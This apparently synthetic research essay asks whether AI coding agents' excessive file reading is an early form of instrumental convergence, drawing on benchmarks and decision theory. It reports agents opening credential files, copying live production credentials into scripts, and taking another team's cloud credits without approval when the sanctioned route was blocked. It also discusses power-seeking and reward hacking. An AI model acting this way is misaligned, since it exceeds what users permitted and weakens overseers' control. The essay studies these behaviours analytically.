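# Is over-investigation by AI agents an early form of instrumental convergence?

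## What over-investigation is and how it might be explained

Over-investigation is reading or searching beyond what an assigned task needs. AI agents that write and repair software often do this. An agent with a small bug to fix may open configuration files, records of past commands and other people's notes before it changes any code. One explanation is that this is an early case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with a wide range of final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as gathering information. Other explanations are that it comes from habits learned in training, or from the instructions and software around the model. Which explanation is right matters mostly for predicting how stronger agents will behave. A habit may fade or stay harmless, but a tendency to gather information for later use would probably become more dangerous as agents get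 better at using what they find.

### How a coding agent works

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. The model only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. The harness also supplies the model's tools, instructions and memory. *Agentic Repository Mining* (Härtel, 2026) describes a minimal version of this setup. The model writes a shell command between two tags, and the closing tag stops the text generation. The harness extracts the command, runs it in an isolated container and adds the output to the conversation, and the model continues from there. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness resends the whole conversation each time. The conversation starts with the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that come before the user's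 request. The full record of a run, with every action and result in order, is called its trajectory.

Commercial products follow the same cycle, as OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains for the company's own coding agent. Their harnesses also have to limit how much text they give the model, because it can take in only so much at once, as InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) notes. Every file the agent reads unnecessarily uses up some of that space.

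After pretraining, which teaches it to predict the next piece of text, a model has no particular orientation towards finishing tasks. Developers add one in post-training, largely through reinforcement learning (RL), which makes actions more likely when the runs containing them score well. According to *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, developers reward outputs that follow instructions and company guidelines, and they also reward correct answers to problems with a checkable outcome, such as a coding task that comes with tests. A run on such a task scores well if the tests pass at the end. The number of files the agent opened doesn't affect the score unless the developer adds a penalty for length or cost.

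### What counts as too much reading

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to fix a failing date-parsing test. The agent reads the test and the parser and finds that the parser swaps day and month, which is all it needs to know to fix the bug. Before fixing it, the agent also opens the deployment settings, a credentials file, the shell history (the commands people have typed on that machine) and a colleague's notes. It then corrects the parser, changing nothing else, and reports success after the test passes.

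It is hard to tell which of these file reads were excessive. Deployment settings can determine a time zone or a regional date format, and the shell history might show how the colleague ran the test. A careful programmer who did not yet know the cause could reasonably check both. Reading the credentials file is much harder to defend. There are two ways to judge whether the agent needed to read a file: with hindsight, by what the finished repair depended on, or by what the agent knew when it opened the file. Judging by what the agent knew is fairer because it accounts for the value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding after an observation instead of before it. Researchers mostly judge with hindsight because that gives them something they can count.

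Such a count can include steps an agent takes because it lacks information. In *Sophrosyne*, Jivrajani, Alagappan and Ganesan (2026) gave agents 157 questions to turn into database queries. The agents inspected table structures up to 65% more times than there were tables in the correct query. But they started with only table names and had to look inside a table to learn whether it mattered, so a good part of the excess probably arose because they didn't know which tables were relevant. When the first tool reply also listed tables that were likely to be irrelevant, the excess fell by as much as a factor of 4.6, and accuracy rose by up to about four percentage points.

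The opposite of over-investigation is under-informed action, in which the agent starts editing before it has read what it needs. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), which describes a coding assistant of that name, reports that agents tend to read a file, form a hypothesis and start editing immediately, so they miss relevant code in files they never open.

Both faults can occur in the same run. For *ContextBench* (2026), experienced developers marked the code needed for the repair in each of 1,136 tasks. An agent's recall is the share of the needed code that it read, and its precision is the share of what it read that was needed. On a subset of 500 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 had an average recall of 0.606 and an average precision of 0.301, counted by lines. It missed about two fifths of the lines it needed, and about 70% of the lines it read were surplus. In the same harness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral's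 Devstral 2 scored higher on precision than on recall, whether counted by files, blocks or lines. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that all four models it compared favour recall over precision. Härtel's agents were also selective, and used search commands to see only the lines they wanted from long files. Heavy surplus reading is therefore common, but not inherent to agents.

If the agent in the example had rewritten the deployment settings or deleted the colleague's notes, it would have made an out-of-scope change, which is a separate matter from over-investigation. Reading leaves the files unchanged, so a user who looks only at the finished repair will probably never notice it.

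### Overreach on ordinary requests

Agents sometimes overstep on ordinary requests with no attacker involved. In *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four harnesses (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands) with each of five models, running each pair 500 times. They based their scenarios on 24 kinds of overreach, such as hoarding credentials or deleting too much during a clean-up. Each scenario combines a harmless request with a prepared set of files, and automatic rules check separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it overreached. Of the 10,000 runs, 19.51% contained what Qu and colleagues call overeager behaviour. The rate ranged from 4.8% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2% for OpenHands with GLM-5.

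The database-migration case from Qu and colleagues comes closest to over-investigation. The user asks the agent to move an old database to a new schema and to reuse the existing configuration. The working directory also holds a file, .envrc, with two production credentials that the user has not given permission to access. An agent that stays in scope refers to the database only through an environment variable, a named placeholder that the system fills in later. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 read the schema files, then opened .envrc and copied the live connection string into the migration script. All four agents that Qu and colleagues use to illustrate the case did the same. The request to reuse existing configuration makes reading the file somewhat easier to excuse than copying from it. The rule for this scenario also checks for the credential in the agent's output, so an agent that opened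 the file but didn't use it would probably have passed.

For this reason among others, 19.51% is a poor estimate of how often agents over-investigate. Qu and colleagues count any action outside the request that changes the file system or reads a file the scenario marks as sensitive, and most of the 24 archetypes concern changes. They also flag unrequested new or missing files, even where the user would have welcomed the result, but they don't count needless reading of innocuous files.

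Qu and colleagues call the figure an elicitation rate rather than a natural frequency, because the sampling method steered runs towards scenarios that had already produced overreach, and small alterations added pressure, such as a line about a demo in five minutes or a planted shell history containing a cloud key. The group's earlier benchmark used one fixed set of prompts and narrower detection rules. On the twelve pairs the two benchmarks share, the average was 22.07% in SNARE and 9.76% in the earlier one. Still, credential hoarding appeared in all four harnesses, so the credentials file in the date-parsing example is plausible.

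### Four explanations

The instrumental-convergence explanation starts from the fact that knowing one's surroundings helps with almost any goal. An agent that cannot foresee what it will need benefits from learning where the credentials are, who else uses the machine and what they have been doing. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what AI systems pursue, makes a parallel argument about power, which any AI with a long-term goal can be expected to seek because it is useful for almost all such goals. Whether an agent's information seeking fits this explanation depends on its purpose. Task-bound information seeking is gathering information because it may help with the assigned task. Every competent agent does this, for example when it reads the parser in order to fix it. Open-ended information seeking is gathering information because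 it may serve goals beyond the assigned task. If the agent opened the credentials file for that reason, its doing so would be a warning about future agents.

Trained thoroughness is a general disposition, learned in training, to check more than a task requires. Coding rewards could produce it because a run that misses one necessary file fails its tests and gets little reward, while a run that opens ten unnecessary files and passes can receive full marks. Over many runs, RL would then favour checking, and the disposition would carry over to tasks where it does no good. There is some support for the premise that checking helps runs succeed. In *ContextBench*, models that read more of the required code tended to solve more tasks. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared ten coding agents and found that successful runs had a higher ratio of browsing to other actions. Neither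 result is direct evidence about training, and the *ContextBench* result concerns code that the repair required, not surplus reading.

A more specific explanation is an orientation habit, a learned routine of surveying an unfamiliar environment before acting. The agent lists the directory, opens whatever looks like configuration, checks the recent history and then begins. If this explanation is right, the agent opened the credentials file much as it would have opened a README, because the file was there while it was looking around. Oderinwale's data show that agents have stable procedural patterns. A classifier correctly identified which agent had produced an unfamiliar trajectory 85.7% of the time, and about 60% of the transitions between actions in Claude 4's runs were from one file read to another. Claude 4 also solved 59% of its tasks, well above the older Claude models, so much of this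 reading may have been useful. A smaller model that learned from Claude 3.7's output was about twice as close to it in behaviour as other pairs of models were to each other, so imitation can apparently pass on a habit whether or not the habit still serves a purpose.

The remaining explanation puts the cause outside the model, in prompts and the surrounding software. Developers often tell agents to investigate before acting. The prompt in *KISS Sorcar* instructs the agent to collect relevant information in a file first, so that it doesn't act on too little information. Many projects also keep instruction files for agents, and *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents search more, read more files and run more tests when these files are present. In SNARE, the choice of harness accounted for 56.1% of the explained variation in overeager behaviour, the choice of model for 20.8%, and particular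 combinations of the two for the rest. So the agent in the example may have read the colleague's notes because its instructions amounted to "understand the project first", and with other instructions it might have gone straight to the parser.

### Motive, training cause and trigger

These explanations largely answer different questions, so they compete less than they seem to. The motive is the agent's goal in opening the credentials file. The training cause is whatever was rewarded in training that made agents of this kind likely to open such files. The trigger is what led the agent to read the file in this run.

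Biologists have kept such questions apart for decades. Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, separated a behaviour's function, mechanism, development and evolutionary history. In *Machine behaviour*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) used his scheme to organise research on machines. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) distinguishes ability, motivation and trigger, which is closer to the division used here.

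In the date-parsing run, a line in the system prompt about exploring the project could have triggered the extra reading, and training on tasks where extra reading helped could explain why that line has such a strong effect. Even then, the agent could still be looking for something in particular when it gets to the credentials. If a different prompt stopped the reading, that would not refute instrumental convergence, because an agent with a standing interest in information would also need a trigger to act on it. Proof that RL rewarded thoroughness would not settle the motive either. According to the behavioral selection essay, RL strengthens whatever patterns of computation led to high reward, and these may be goal-seeking or rote.

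Explanations conflict when they give different answers to the same question. For example, if the agent opens the credentials file as part of a fixed routine that runs the same way whatever the contents could be used for, it is not opening that file to serve wider goals, though it might open another file for that reason. Saying that an agent is "after" something need not imply a distinct goal somewhere inside the network. The behavioral selection essay treats a motivation as a model of the AI's behaviour that helps predict its decisions. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Even if that is right, experiments can help show which description better predicts what agents do in situations their training did not cover.

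### What "early" would have to mean

Over-investigation is an early form of instrumental convergence only if the mechanism that produces it today is a weaker form of the one that the instrumental convergence thesis predicts in more capable agents. A power-seeking agent would probably also start by surveying its environment and looking for ways to gain access, but this similarity in behavior doesn't establish that the mechanism is the same.

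*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay, uses reward hacking, in which an AI scores well by means its developers did not intend, to show why the mechanism matters. Two AIs could behave identically in training for different reasons. As their abilities grew, one with a coherent interest in reward would find more creative ways to get it, while one with a patchwork of narrow motivations tuned to its training tasks probably would not.

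The same goes for two agents that both open the credentials file. If both became far more capable, the one that opened it because access might be useful later should become more selective. It would skip the colleague's notes if they held nothing useful, remember the key, and look for other keys in places that no instruction mentioned. The one that opened it during a routine survey has no reason to do any of this, and may drop the survey once it can tell immediately that the fault is in the parser. Both agents could end up reading less, so the amount of reading is weak evidence of which kind an agent is. Which files the agent still opens, and what it does with them, should be more informative.

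An intermediate possibility is that later training replaces a reading habit with open-ended information seeking. The behavioral selection essay argues that training on varied tasks favours general motivations over piecemeal habits, because general motivations still work in situations for which the AI has no habit. It allows that habits may be enough if developers use only a few kinds of reward. If the replacement did happen, the habit would have come before the motive without being a weak form of it, and finding the habit in today's agents would be little evidence about whether the change was coming.

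## Why information is useful for almost any goal

The claim that agents with very different goals would all seek information predates language-model agents. It comes from arguments about idealised agents, which always choose the action that best serves their goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His running example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. The robot needs computing power to search for moves, so it has a reason to acquire more. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a talk on the paper, lists space, time, free energy and matter as resources that help with almost all goals. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds that systems will be motivated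 to acquire information by trading, spying, breaking in or building better sensors.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the idea "instrumental convergence" and gave it the form that later writers mostly argue about. He argues that some things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, though doing so helps people with most of what they want. Likewise, an agent can seek information without being curious, as long as it has a goal and is intelligent enough to see that the information would help.

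In section 2.3 of the paper, on cognitive enhancement, Bostrom argues that better reasoning leads to better decisions, and that for similar reasons agents will tend to value many kinds of information. But he adds that an agent has no general reason to seek knowledge it can't use, since it may not value knowledge for its own sake. It may also forgo useful knowledge that takes too much time, effort or storage, or rely on expert advice instead. His extreme case is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. So Bostrom did not predict an agent that reads everything within reach, unless reading uses almost no resources.

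### What a file is worth

In a footnote, Bostrom gives the usual way to calculate the value of information, the expected gain from deciding after an observation instead of before it. For a file $F$ that might turn out to have any of several contents $f$, this is

$$V(F) = \sum_f P(f)\,\max_a EU(a \mid f) \;-\; \max_a EU(a)$$

$P(f)$ is the probability of finding contents $f$. $EU(a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ given what the agent knows now, or the average of how good its possible outcomes are, weighted by their probabilities. $EU(a \mid f)$ is the same average after the agent has read $f$, and "max" means the value for the best available action.

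Suppose two causes fit what the agent has seen so far of the date-parsing bug. There is a 0.7 probability that the parser swaps day and month, and a 0.3 probability that the test machine has the wrong regional setting. The agent has one attempt at a repair, and a passing test scores 1 while a failing test scores 0. If it acts now, it should edit the parser, for an expected score of 0.7. The test log would show which cause is real, so if the agent reads it first, it always picks the right repair and scores 1. Reading the log therefore raises its expected score by 0.3.

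The deployment settings are worth much less. Suppose the agent now knows the cause, and the repair it has planned will pass with probability 0.95. In one case out of a hundred, the settings would reveal an unusual date format that breaks this repair but that a different repair could handle. Reading them raises the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.96, so they are worth 0.01. (With the 5% failure rate built in from the start, the log would be worth 0.285 instead of 0.3.)

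Information has value in this sense only if it could change a decision, so the colleague's notes can be worth nothing even if they are about the bug. Suppose the notes contain a guess at the cause, and the agent could read them before the log. With probability one third they would raise the agent's confidence in the parser explanation from 0.7 to 0.9, and with probability two thirds they would lower it to 0.6. The agent learns something in both cases, but it edits the parser either way and still succeeds 70% of the time on average.

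Reading also has a price, in time, computing costs and space in the model's limited input. If we put that price on the same scale as success, it determines which files the agent should open:

| Price of one read | Test log (worth 0.3) | Deployment settings (worth 0.01) | Colleague's notes (worth 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | skip | skip | skip |
| 0.05 | read | skip | skip |
| 0.005 | read | read | skip |
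| 0 | read | read | no preference |

These values depend on what the agent already knows. If it were 99% sure that the parser was at fault, the log would be worth only 0.01. If the shell history contained a copy of the log, that copy would be worth 0.3 to an agent that hadn't seen the log and nothing to one that had. So this task gives a more capable agent less reason to read anything else, because it can guess the cause from the failing test alone.

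### Why free information never hurts on average

None of the values above is negative. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs correctly. Janina Hosiasson had already proved the central result in 1931, in a paper that later writers neglected (Torsell, 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence*). Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, traces the underlying definition to Hosiasson, Frank Ramsey, David Blackwell and Good.

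The proof is short, and Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, set it out in full. In the notation used here it goes like this:

1. Let $a^*$ be the best action without reading the file. Its expected utility is the average of its expected utilities over everything the file might contain, so $EU(a^*) = \sum_f P(f)\,EU(a^* \mid f)$.
2. Whatever the file turns out to contain, the agent can still take $a^*$ after reading it. The best action given $f$ is therefore at least as good as $a^*$ given $f$, so $\max_a EU(a \mid f) \geq EU(a^* \mid f)$.
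3. Multiply both sides by $P(f)$ and add up over all $f$. The left side becomes the expected utility of reading first, and the right side becomes $EU(a^*)$. The difference between them is $V(F)$, which therefore can't be negative.

The value is above zero exactly when the file has some chance of containing something that would make another action strictly better than $a^*$. Ahmed and Salow compare this to tax policy, where a government that can pick the best tax regime for each state will do at least as well as one that has to pick a single regime for the whole country.

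Information is "free" in this theorem only if getting it takes no money, time or other resources and doesn't make the agent miss other opportunities. Looking must also not change anything that affects whether the agent's actions succeed, so the theorem doesn't cover a credentials file that sets off an alarm when someone opens it.

Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can fail even when looking is free. Their first counterexample is an unmarked clock with a hand that can point in 60 directions. A glance tells you the hand's position only to within one either way. You can bet 60 cents that the position is odd, or that it is even, and win a dollar if you are right. Before looking, you have an even chance of being right. If the hand is at 53, a glance tells you only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so you bet on even and lose. The same happens at every position, so you would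 do better not to look. Agents with imprecise beliefs, who can't put a single number on each probability, raise a separate problem. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2022) defends decision theories that permit, but don't require, such agents to avoid free evidence.

I doubt the clock example matters much for coding agents, because a text file is rarely ambiguous in that way. The assumption of correct updating matters more. An agent that reads misleading notes and abandons a correct diagnosis is worse off for having read them. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that agents weigh evidence properly.

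### Which files could matter at all

An outside observer usually doesn't know the probabilities in the formula. Without them, a diagram of what influences what is still enough to tell whether a file could have any value for a given decision. A causal influence diagram has nodes for facts about the world, the agent's decision and utility, with arrows from causes to effects. In the bug example, the bug's true cause has arrows to the test log and the test result. The agent's choice of repair also has an arrow to the test result, which is what the agent cares about.

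An observation can have value for a decision, under some choice of probabilities, if an open path connects it to a utility that the decision affects. If there is no open path, the observation is worthless whatever the probabilities are. A path can follow arrows in either direction, and we check whether it is open while holding fixed the decision and whatever else the agent knows when it decides. Knowing a fact in the middle of a path closes the path, because the observation then adds nothing through it. The exception is a fact that two arrows on the path both point into, which keeps the path closed unless the agent knows that fact or one of its effects.

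The test log has an open path back to the true cause and on to the test result. The deployment settings also have an open path, because the date format affects whether a repair works. The path from the copy of the log in the shell history runs through the log itself, so reading the log closes it. Notes about an unrelated project have no path. Notes that contain a guess at the cause have an open path but were worth nothing with the numbers above, so an open path doesn't prove that a file is worth reading.

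The credentials file has no path to the test result. It would matter to the agent only if the diagram included something else the agent cares about, such as access to the production database, and a decision that affects it. An agent that seeks information only for its task has one utility node, while an agent with an open-ended interest in information has others as well. But the agent may not know the diagram's structure before it opens any files. A file called "config" could contain almost anything, so a sensible estimate of its value has to average over the possibilities.

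### When nobody knows the goal

The calculations so far assume a known goal, whereas instrumental convergence is supposed to help us predict agents whose goals we don't know. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) gives a precise version of the thesis for that case. He represents a situation as a decision tree, in which the agent chooses at some points, chance determines what happens at others, and each branch ends in an outcome. Each plan the agent could follow produces a lottery (a probability distribution over outcomes).

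The agent maximises expected utility, but its utility function is a random draw. Tarsney puts three conditions on the draw, all meant to capture ignorance about the agent's goals:

- It treats all outcomes alike, so swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally probable function.
- It doesn't rule out any region of possible utility functions in advance.
- The chance that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes is zero.

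He then defines three strengths of convergence for a ranking of situations (by power, for instance). Suppose a random agent has to choose between two situations, one ranked higher than the other. The ranking is *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher one as the lower one, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher one, and *absolutely* convergent if it chooses the higher one with probability 1. In each case, this has to hold for every random draw that meets the conditions.

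In Tarsney's simplest definition, one situation gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some additional ones. His Proposition 1 is that power in this sense is strictly convergent. Additional lotteries can't make the best available one worse, and for each additional lottery, some utility functions rank it above everything in the smaller set. Since a random agent has some chance of having one of these functions, it is more likely to choose the larger set than the smaller one. Proposition 2 is that if the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes strictly prefers the larger set, which makes the convergence absolute.

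These propositions apply to free information because the agent can ignore it. After reading the file, the agent can still do whatever it would have done without reading it, so it keeps every lottery it had. It may also gain lotteries, because it can now choose its action based on the contents. This result is closely related to Good's theorem, as Tarsney notes, but it doesn't require us to know the agent's goal.

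On its own this gives only weak convergence, since the file might add no lotteries. The bug example shows the difference when simplified to two outcomes (Tarsney's proofs assume at least three). Without the log, the agent can give the test any chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.7, by changing the regional setting, editing the parser or choosing randomly between them. With the log, it can achieve any chance from 0 to 1, which helps both an agent trying to make the test pass and a saboteur trying to make it fail. The colleague's guess at the cause adds nothing, because acting on it can't move the chance of passing outside the original range.

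The credentials file is useless to a coding agent that cares only about the test result, but it may be very useful to one that also cares who controls the production database. Tarsney's random agents have preferences over all outcomes, so many of them would want the file. The proofs don't establish which kind of agent we have.

Tarsney also thinks his results may have limited predictive use. Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, so neither option's set of lotteries contains the other's. Reading a file is such a choice whenever it uses time or other resources. He proves that no notion of power can rank every pair of situations and still be convergent in the way he needs. For example, suppose there are four outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one and leave the other three equally likely, or raise one to a probability of one half and leave the others at one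 sixth each. An agent that hates one outcome and is equally happy with the rest will rule out the one it hates, while an agent that values only one outcome will raise the probability of that one. Without knowing more about how the agent got its goals, we can't say which choice is more likely.

The propositions still imply that an agent will accept some loss or risk to read a file that extends its options in every direction, because reading the file leaves the agent strictly better off. How much loss or risk it will accept depends on its goal.

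### From useful to pursued

Bostrom argues that if something would be useful to agents, they will probably pursue it. The philosophers Gallow and Thorstad object to that inference. In a draft of *Instrumental divergence*, Gallow observes that being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Some people reply that such drawbacks would be small for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a drawback is just something the agent doesn't want, so people who reply this way are assuming something about the agent's desires. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and improve its mind on the way.

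Gallow draws the agent's desires at random, as Tarsney does, but allows the agent to care about its own actions as well as their results. For any two complete plans, a random agent is then as likely to prefer one as the other. But Gallow finds that random agents are biased towards plans that leave less to chance, towards keeping their own desires and towards choices that give them more choices later. He finds no general bias towards cognitive enhancement, which may leave more to chance because the agent can't foresee what it will choose afterwards. A commenter on the draft objected that Gallow's models leave out actions that put the agent in a better position for later. Gallow replied that the bias towards more choices and the bias against unpredictability oppose each other in such cases, and that he had no idea which would be stronger.

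In the bug example, if only the test result counts, every random agent that isn't indifferent to it will read the free log. This changes if the agent can also care about whether it reads and which repair it makes. If every combination of reading or not reading, repair and test result has its own utility, drawn independently from the same normal distribution, the probability that the agent prefers to read is only about 56%. Reading still has an advantage because the agent can choose a repair separately for each cause, but the agent may happen to dislike the combinations that involve reading.

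For ordinary files, I think the model with only the test result is closer to the truth, since it is hard to see why an agent would care about having opened a log. Credentials are different because developers try to train agents to leave some things alone, and if this works, the agent has an aversion to the action itself. Tarsney concedes that allowing for such aversions would rule out absolute convergence. He thinks weak and strict convergence might survive, because if we know nothing about the agent, an aversion is no more likely than an attraction. We usually do know something about a trained agent, so this reasoning may not apply to it.

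*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) also distinguishes between something being useful to an agent, the agent pursuing it, and the agent pursuing it to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument about over-investigation doesn't require pursuit to a catastrophic degree. An agent that would find a file useful usually has little reason not to read it, because reading a log, for example, takes little effort and harms nobody. It has a much stronger reason not to open a credentials file without the user's permission, if it puts any weight on permission.

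Thorstad's objection to formal arguments about "most" goals seems more serious to me. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed that most ways of shuffling an agent's rewards among the possible states favour keeping options open. Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. A decent person who could help an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her, so most shufflings of that person's values would favour one of the crimes. But the person helps her because of the values they actually have. He also shows that designers could easily change which option most shufflings favour. If they replaced the single state of being shut down with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, the same reasoning would imply that most agents should go there and stay. Tarsney's theorems have a different setting but also rely on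 randomly drawn goals, so they face the same difficulty when used to predict what a particular trained model will do.

Tarsney would probably accept much of this, though he defends his results against Gallow's complaint that power is trivially useful on some definitions of it. He says the propositions are elementary but show that agents may run risks to get more power, and that they cover survival and information in one argument. But he does not argue that the goals of real AI systems resemble random draws, and he allows that these systems may predictably have values that make them disinclined to seek power.

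There is a strong case that information is useful for a very wide range of goals. Whether an agent will seek it depends on the downsides of getting it, including anything the agent dislikes about doing so. The theory doesn't establish whether today's coding agents have any goals that a stranger's credentials would help them achieve.

### Thirty-two paperclips and nearly free reading

An agent can read far too much even if its goal is very limited. In another footnote, Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use spare resources to verify that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications, and then run further batches of tests. Each batch is worth much less than the one before, but the agent keeps testing, and keeps acquiring resources to test with, as long as testing has no relevant downside and no other action has higher expected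 utility.

An agent will keep checking for long only if the penalty for each check is very small. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a fault, and each check finds and fixes a remaining fault 90% of the time. The first check is worth 0.009, the second 0.0009 and the third 0.00009. If the penalty is 0.001 per check, the agent checks once. If the penalty is a hundredth of that, it checks three times, and it checks forever only if there is no penalty.

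When an agent opens many different files, the value of each read needn't shrink so quickly. Suppose a project has 1,000 files, and reading any one of them would add 0.0001 to the chance of a successful repair, regardless of which others the agent has read. The agent should open none of them if the penalty for each read is slightly more than 0.0001, and all 1,000 if it is slightly less. It would open all 1,000 with no goal beyond the repair, even though nearly all of the files would turn out to be useless and the search would look wildly excessive to someone reviewing the trajectory afterwards.

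The relevant drawbacks of extra reading are those for the agent, which may differ from those for the user. The user pays for the computing and waits for the result. If training never penalised the model for extra reading, the model may behave as if it had no drawbacks.

An agent that reads to achieve a goal should therefore be selective. It should start with the files likely to be worth the most relative to the resources needed to read them, and stop when none of the rest are worth opening. It should skip a file if it already knows the information in it. If reading uses any resources at all, it should also skip files that can't affect anything it cares about. If reading uses none, the theory doesn't predict whether the agent will open those files, because opening and skipping them are equally good. The agent should read a lot only when reading uses almost no resources, and should read less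 when reading uses more.

We would need to test whether real agents respond to price like this. If an agent kept opening useless files as the price rose, it would either be badly misjudging what they contain or not be reading to achieve a goal at all. Instrumental convergence would better explain an agent that paid to open files irrelevant to its task and chose ones useful for something else.

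## The case that agents over-investigate in pursuit of goals

Tarsney's random agents could want anything, but a coding agent has at least one goal that nobody disputes, which is the task its user has just given it. The best goal-based explanation of over-investigation starts from that task and makes no claims about hidden goals:

1. An agent with a task chooses its actions partly by how much they help to complete it.
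2. On nearly every task, the agent lacks some information that would raise its chance of success.
3. Reading costs the agent very little.
4. A capable agent can see that it lacks information and that reading is cheap, without anyone pointing this out.

Capable agents will therefore read widely on almost any task, even if their instructions don't mention reading. An agent repairing a parser and an agent reconciling a company's accounts have very different goals, but both have a reason to gather information before they act.

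The premise about missing information has the most support. Good's theorem and Tarsney's result explain why such information is worth having, and the code that GPT-5 missed in *ContextBench* shows that agents lack it in practice. The premise about cost depends on whether developers penalise extra reading in training.

The other two premises are easier to doubt. An agent could finish most of its tasks by following routines that usually work, without weighing what each action adds. And a model that can fix difficult bugs might still be bad at judging which files are worth opening.

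### A modest version and a strong version

The argument supports only a modest version of the view, in which agents over-investigate only to find information for the task at hand. The agent can't tell which files matter until it has opened them, and opening them takes little effort, so it reads a lot that it doesn't need. In the date-parsing example, this could explain why the agent opened the deployment settings, but not why it opened the credentials file, unless it mistakenly expected the repair to need the database.

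In the strong version, agents also do open-ended information seeking. The assigned task can't motivate this, so the strong version has to assume that the agent has another goal that outlasts the task. That goal needn't be sinister. For example, an agent that expects more requests from the same user might collect background on the project to do better next time.

The strong version also needs an assumption about memory. A key that a model finds in a credentials file can serve a wider goal only if the model uses it during the same run or saves it where a later agent will look. The earlier premises about capability and the low effort of reading still apply, but the agent must also be able to think beyond the end of its task.

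People who worry about instrumental convergence mostly worry that agents will accumulate access, resources and knowledge and later use them against human wishes. That worry depends on the strong version being true. The modest version also fits the definition of instrumental convergence, because agents with many different tasks all seek information, but each agent's interest in the information ends when its task does. Such an agent can still cause harm, because if it will read anything to finish a task, it may read what its user wanted to keep private.

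An agent that works out what would help it fix a bug, and then finds it, already has most of the abilities that a future agent with a long-term goal would use, but it lacks such a goal. Evidence for the modest version would therefore partly settle whether over-investigation is an early form of instrumental convergence. It would show that agents seek information as a means to an end, but not that they will ever have ends beyond their tasks.

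### When the official route is closed

If agents choose actions because they help with the task, they should try a wider range of actions when the ordinary way of finishing stops working. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this with seven workplace tasks that agents carry out in a terminal. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a cloud service is about to exceed its budget. The agent is supposed to scale services down or request an extension, but it could also take credits from another team without the required approval. The prompt doesn't point to the shortcut, so the agent has to discover it from the surrounding policies, logs and tools.

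Every task comes in eight variants, which change the rules, the stakes, the monitoring, the usefulness of the shortcut or the state of the official procedure. Ten models attempted each of the 56 task variants three times, for 1,680 runs. A program checked the state of the environment to decide whether the agent had taken the shortcut, so the result didn't depend on how the agent explained itself. After reading transcripts, the researchers added two cases that the program had not counted.

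Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Policy on the shortcut | Official procedure | Other conditions | Shortcut taken (of 210 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | works | none (baseline) | 4 |
| Forbidden | works | monitoring | 6 |
| Forbidden | works | critical stakes | 4 |
| Forbidden | works | critical stakes in existential terms | 3 |
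| Vague | works | none | 14 |
| Permitted | works | none | 17 |
| Permitted | works | shortcut is useless | 1 |
| Forbidden | blocked | none | 37 |

Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the rate of shortcut use by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline. Even then, agents did not take the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs, and in most of those runs they did not finish the task. Given the same budget shortfall, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 took another team's credits, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task incomplete.

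The two variants that permit the shortcut are better evidence about motive, because agents break no rule by taking it. Agents took the shortcut 17 times when it was useful and once when it wasn't. If they tried every tool they found out of habit, they should have used the useless shortcut about as often as the useful one.

Higher stakes made no difference, but this seems to be only weak evidence against a goal-based explanation. An agent that cares about success should presumably try harder when success matters more, but the official procedure worked in the high-stakes variants. Agents completed 98.9% of the valid runs in which it worked, so a shortcut could hardly improve their results. A better test would combine high stakes with a blocked procedure, which the benchmark doesn't do.

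Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also audited the transcripts of all 86 cases with a model's help, and judged that in 83 of them the agent used the shortcut to complete its assigned task. In 74 of those 83 cases, the agent tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had already opened the relevant policy or another document that set out the limit.

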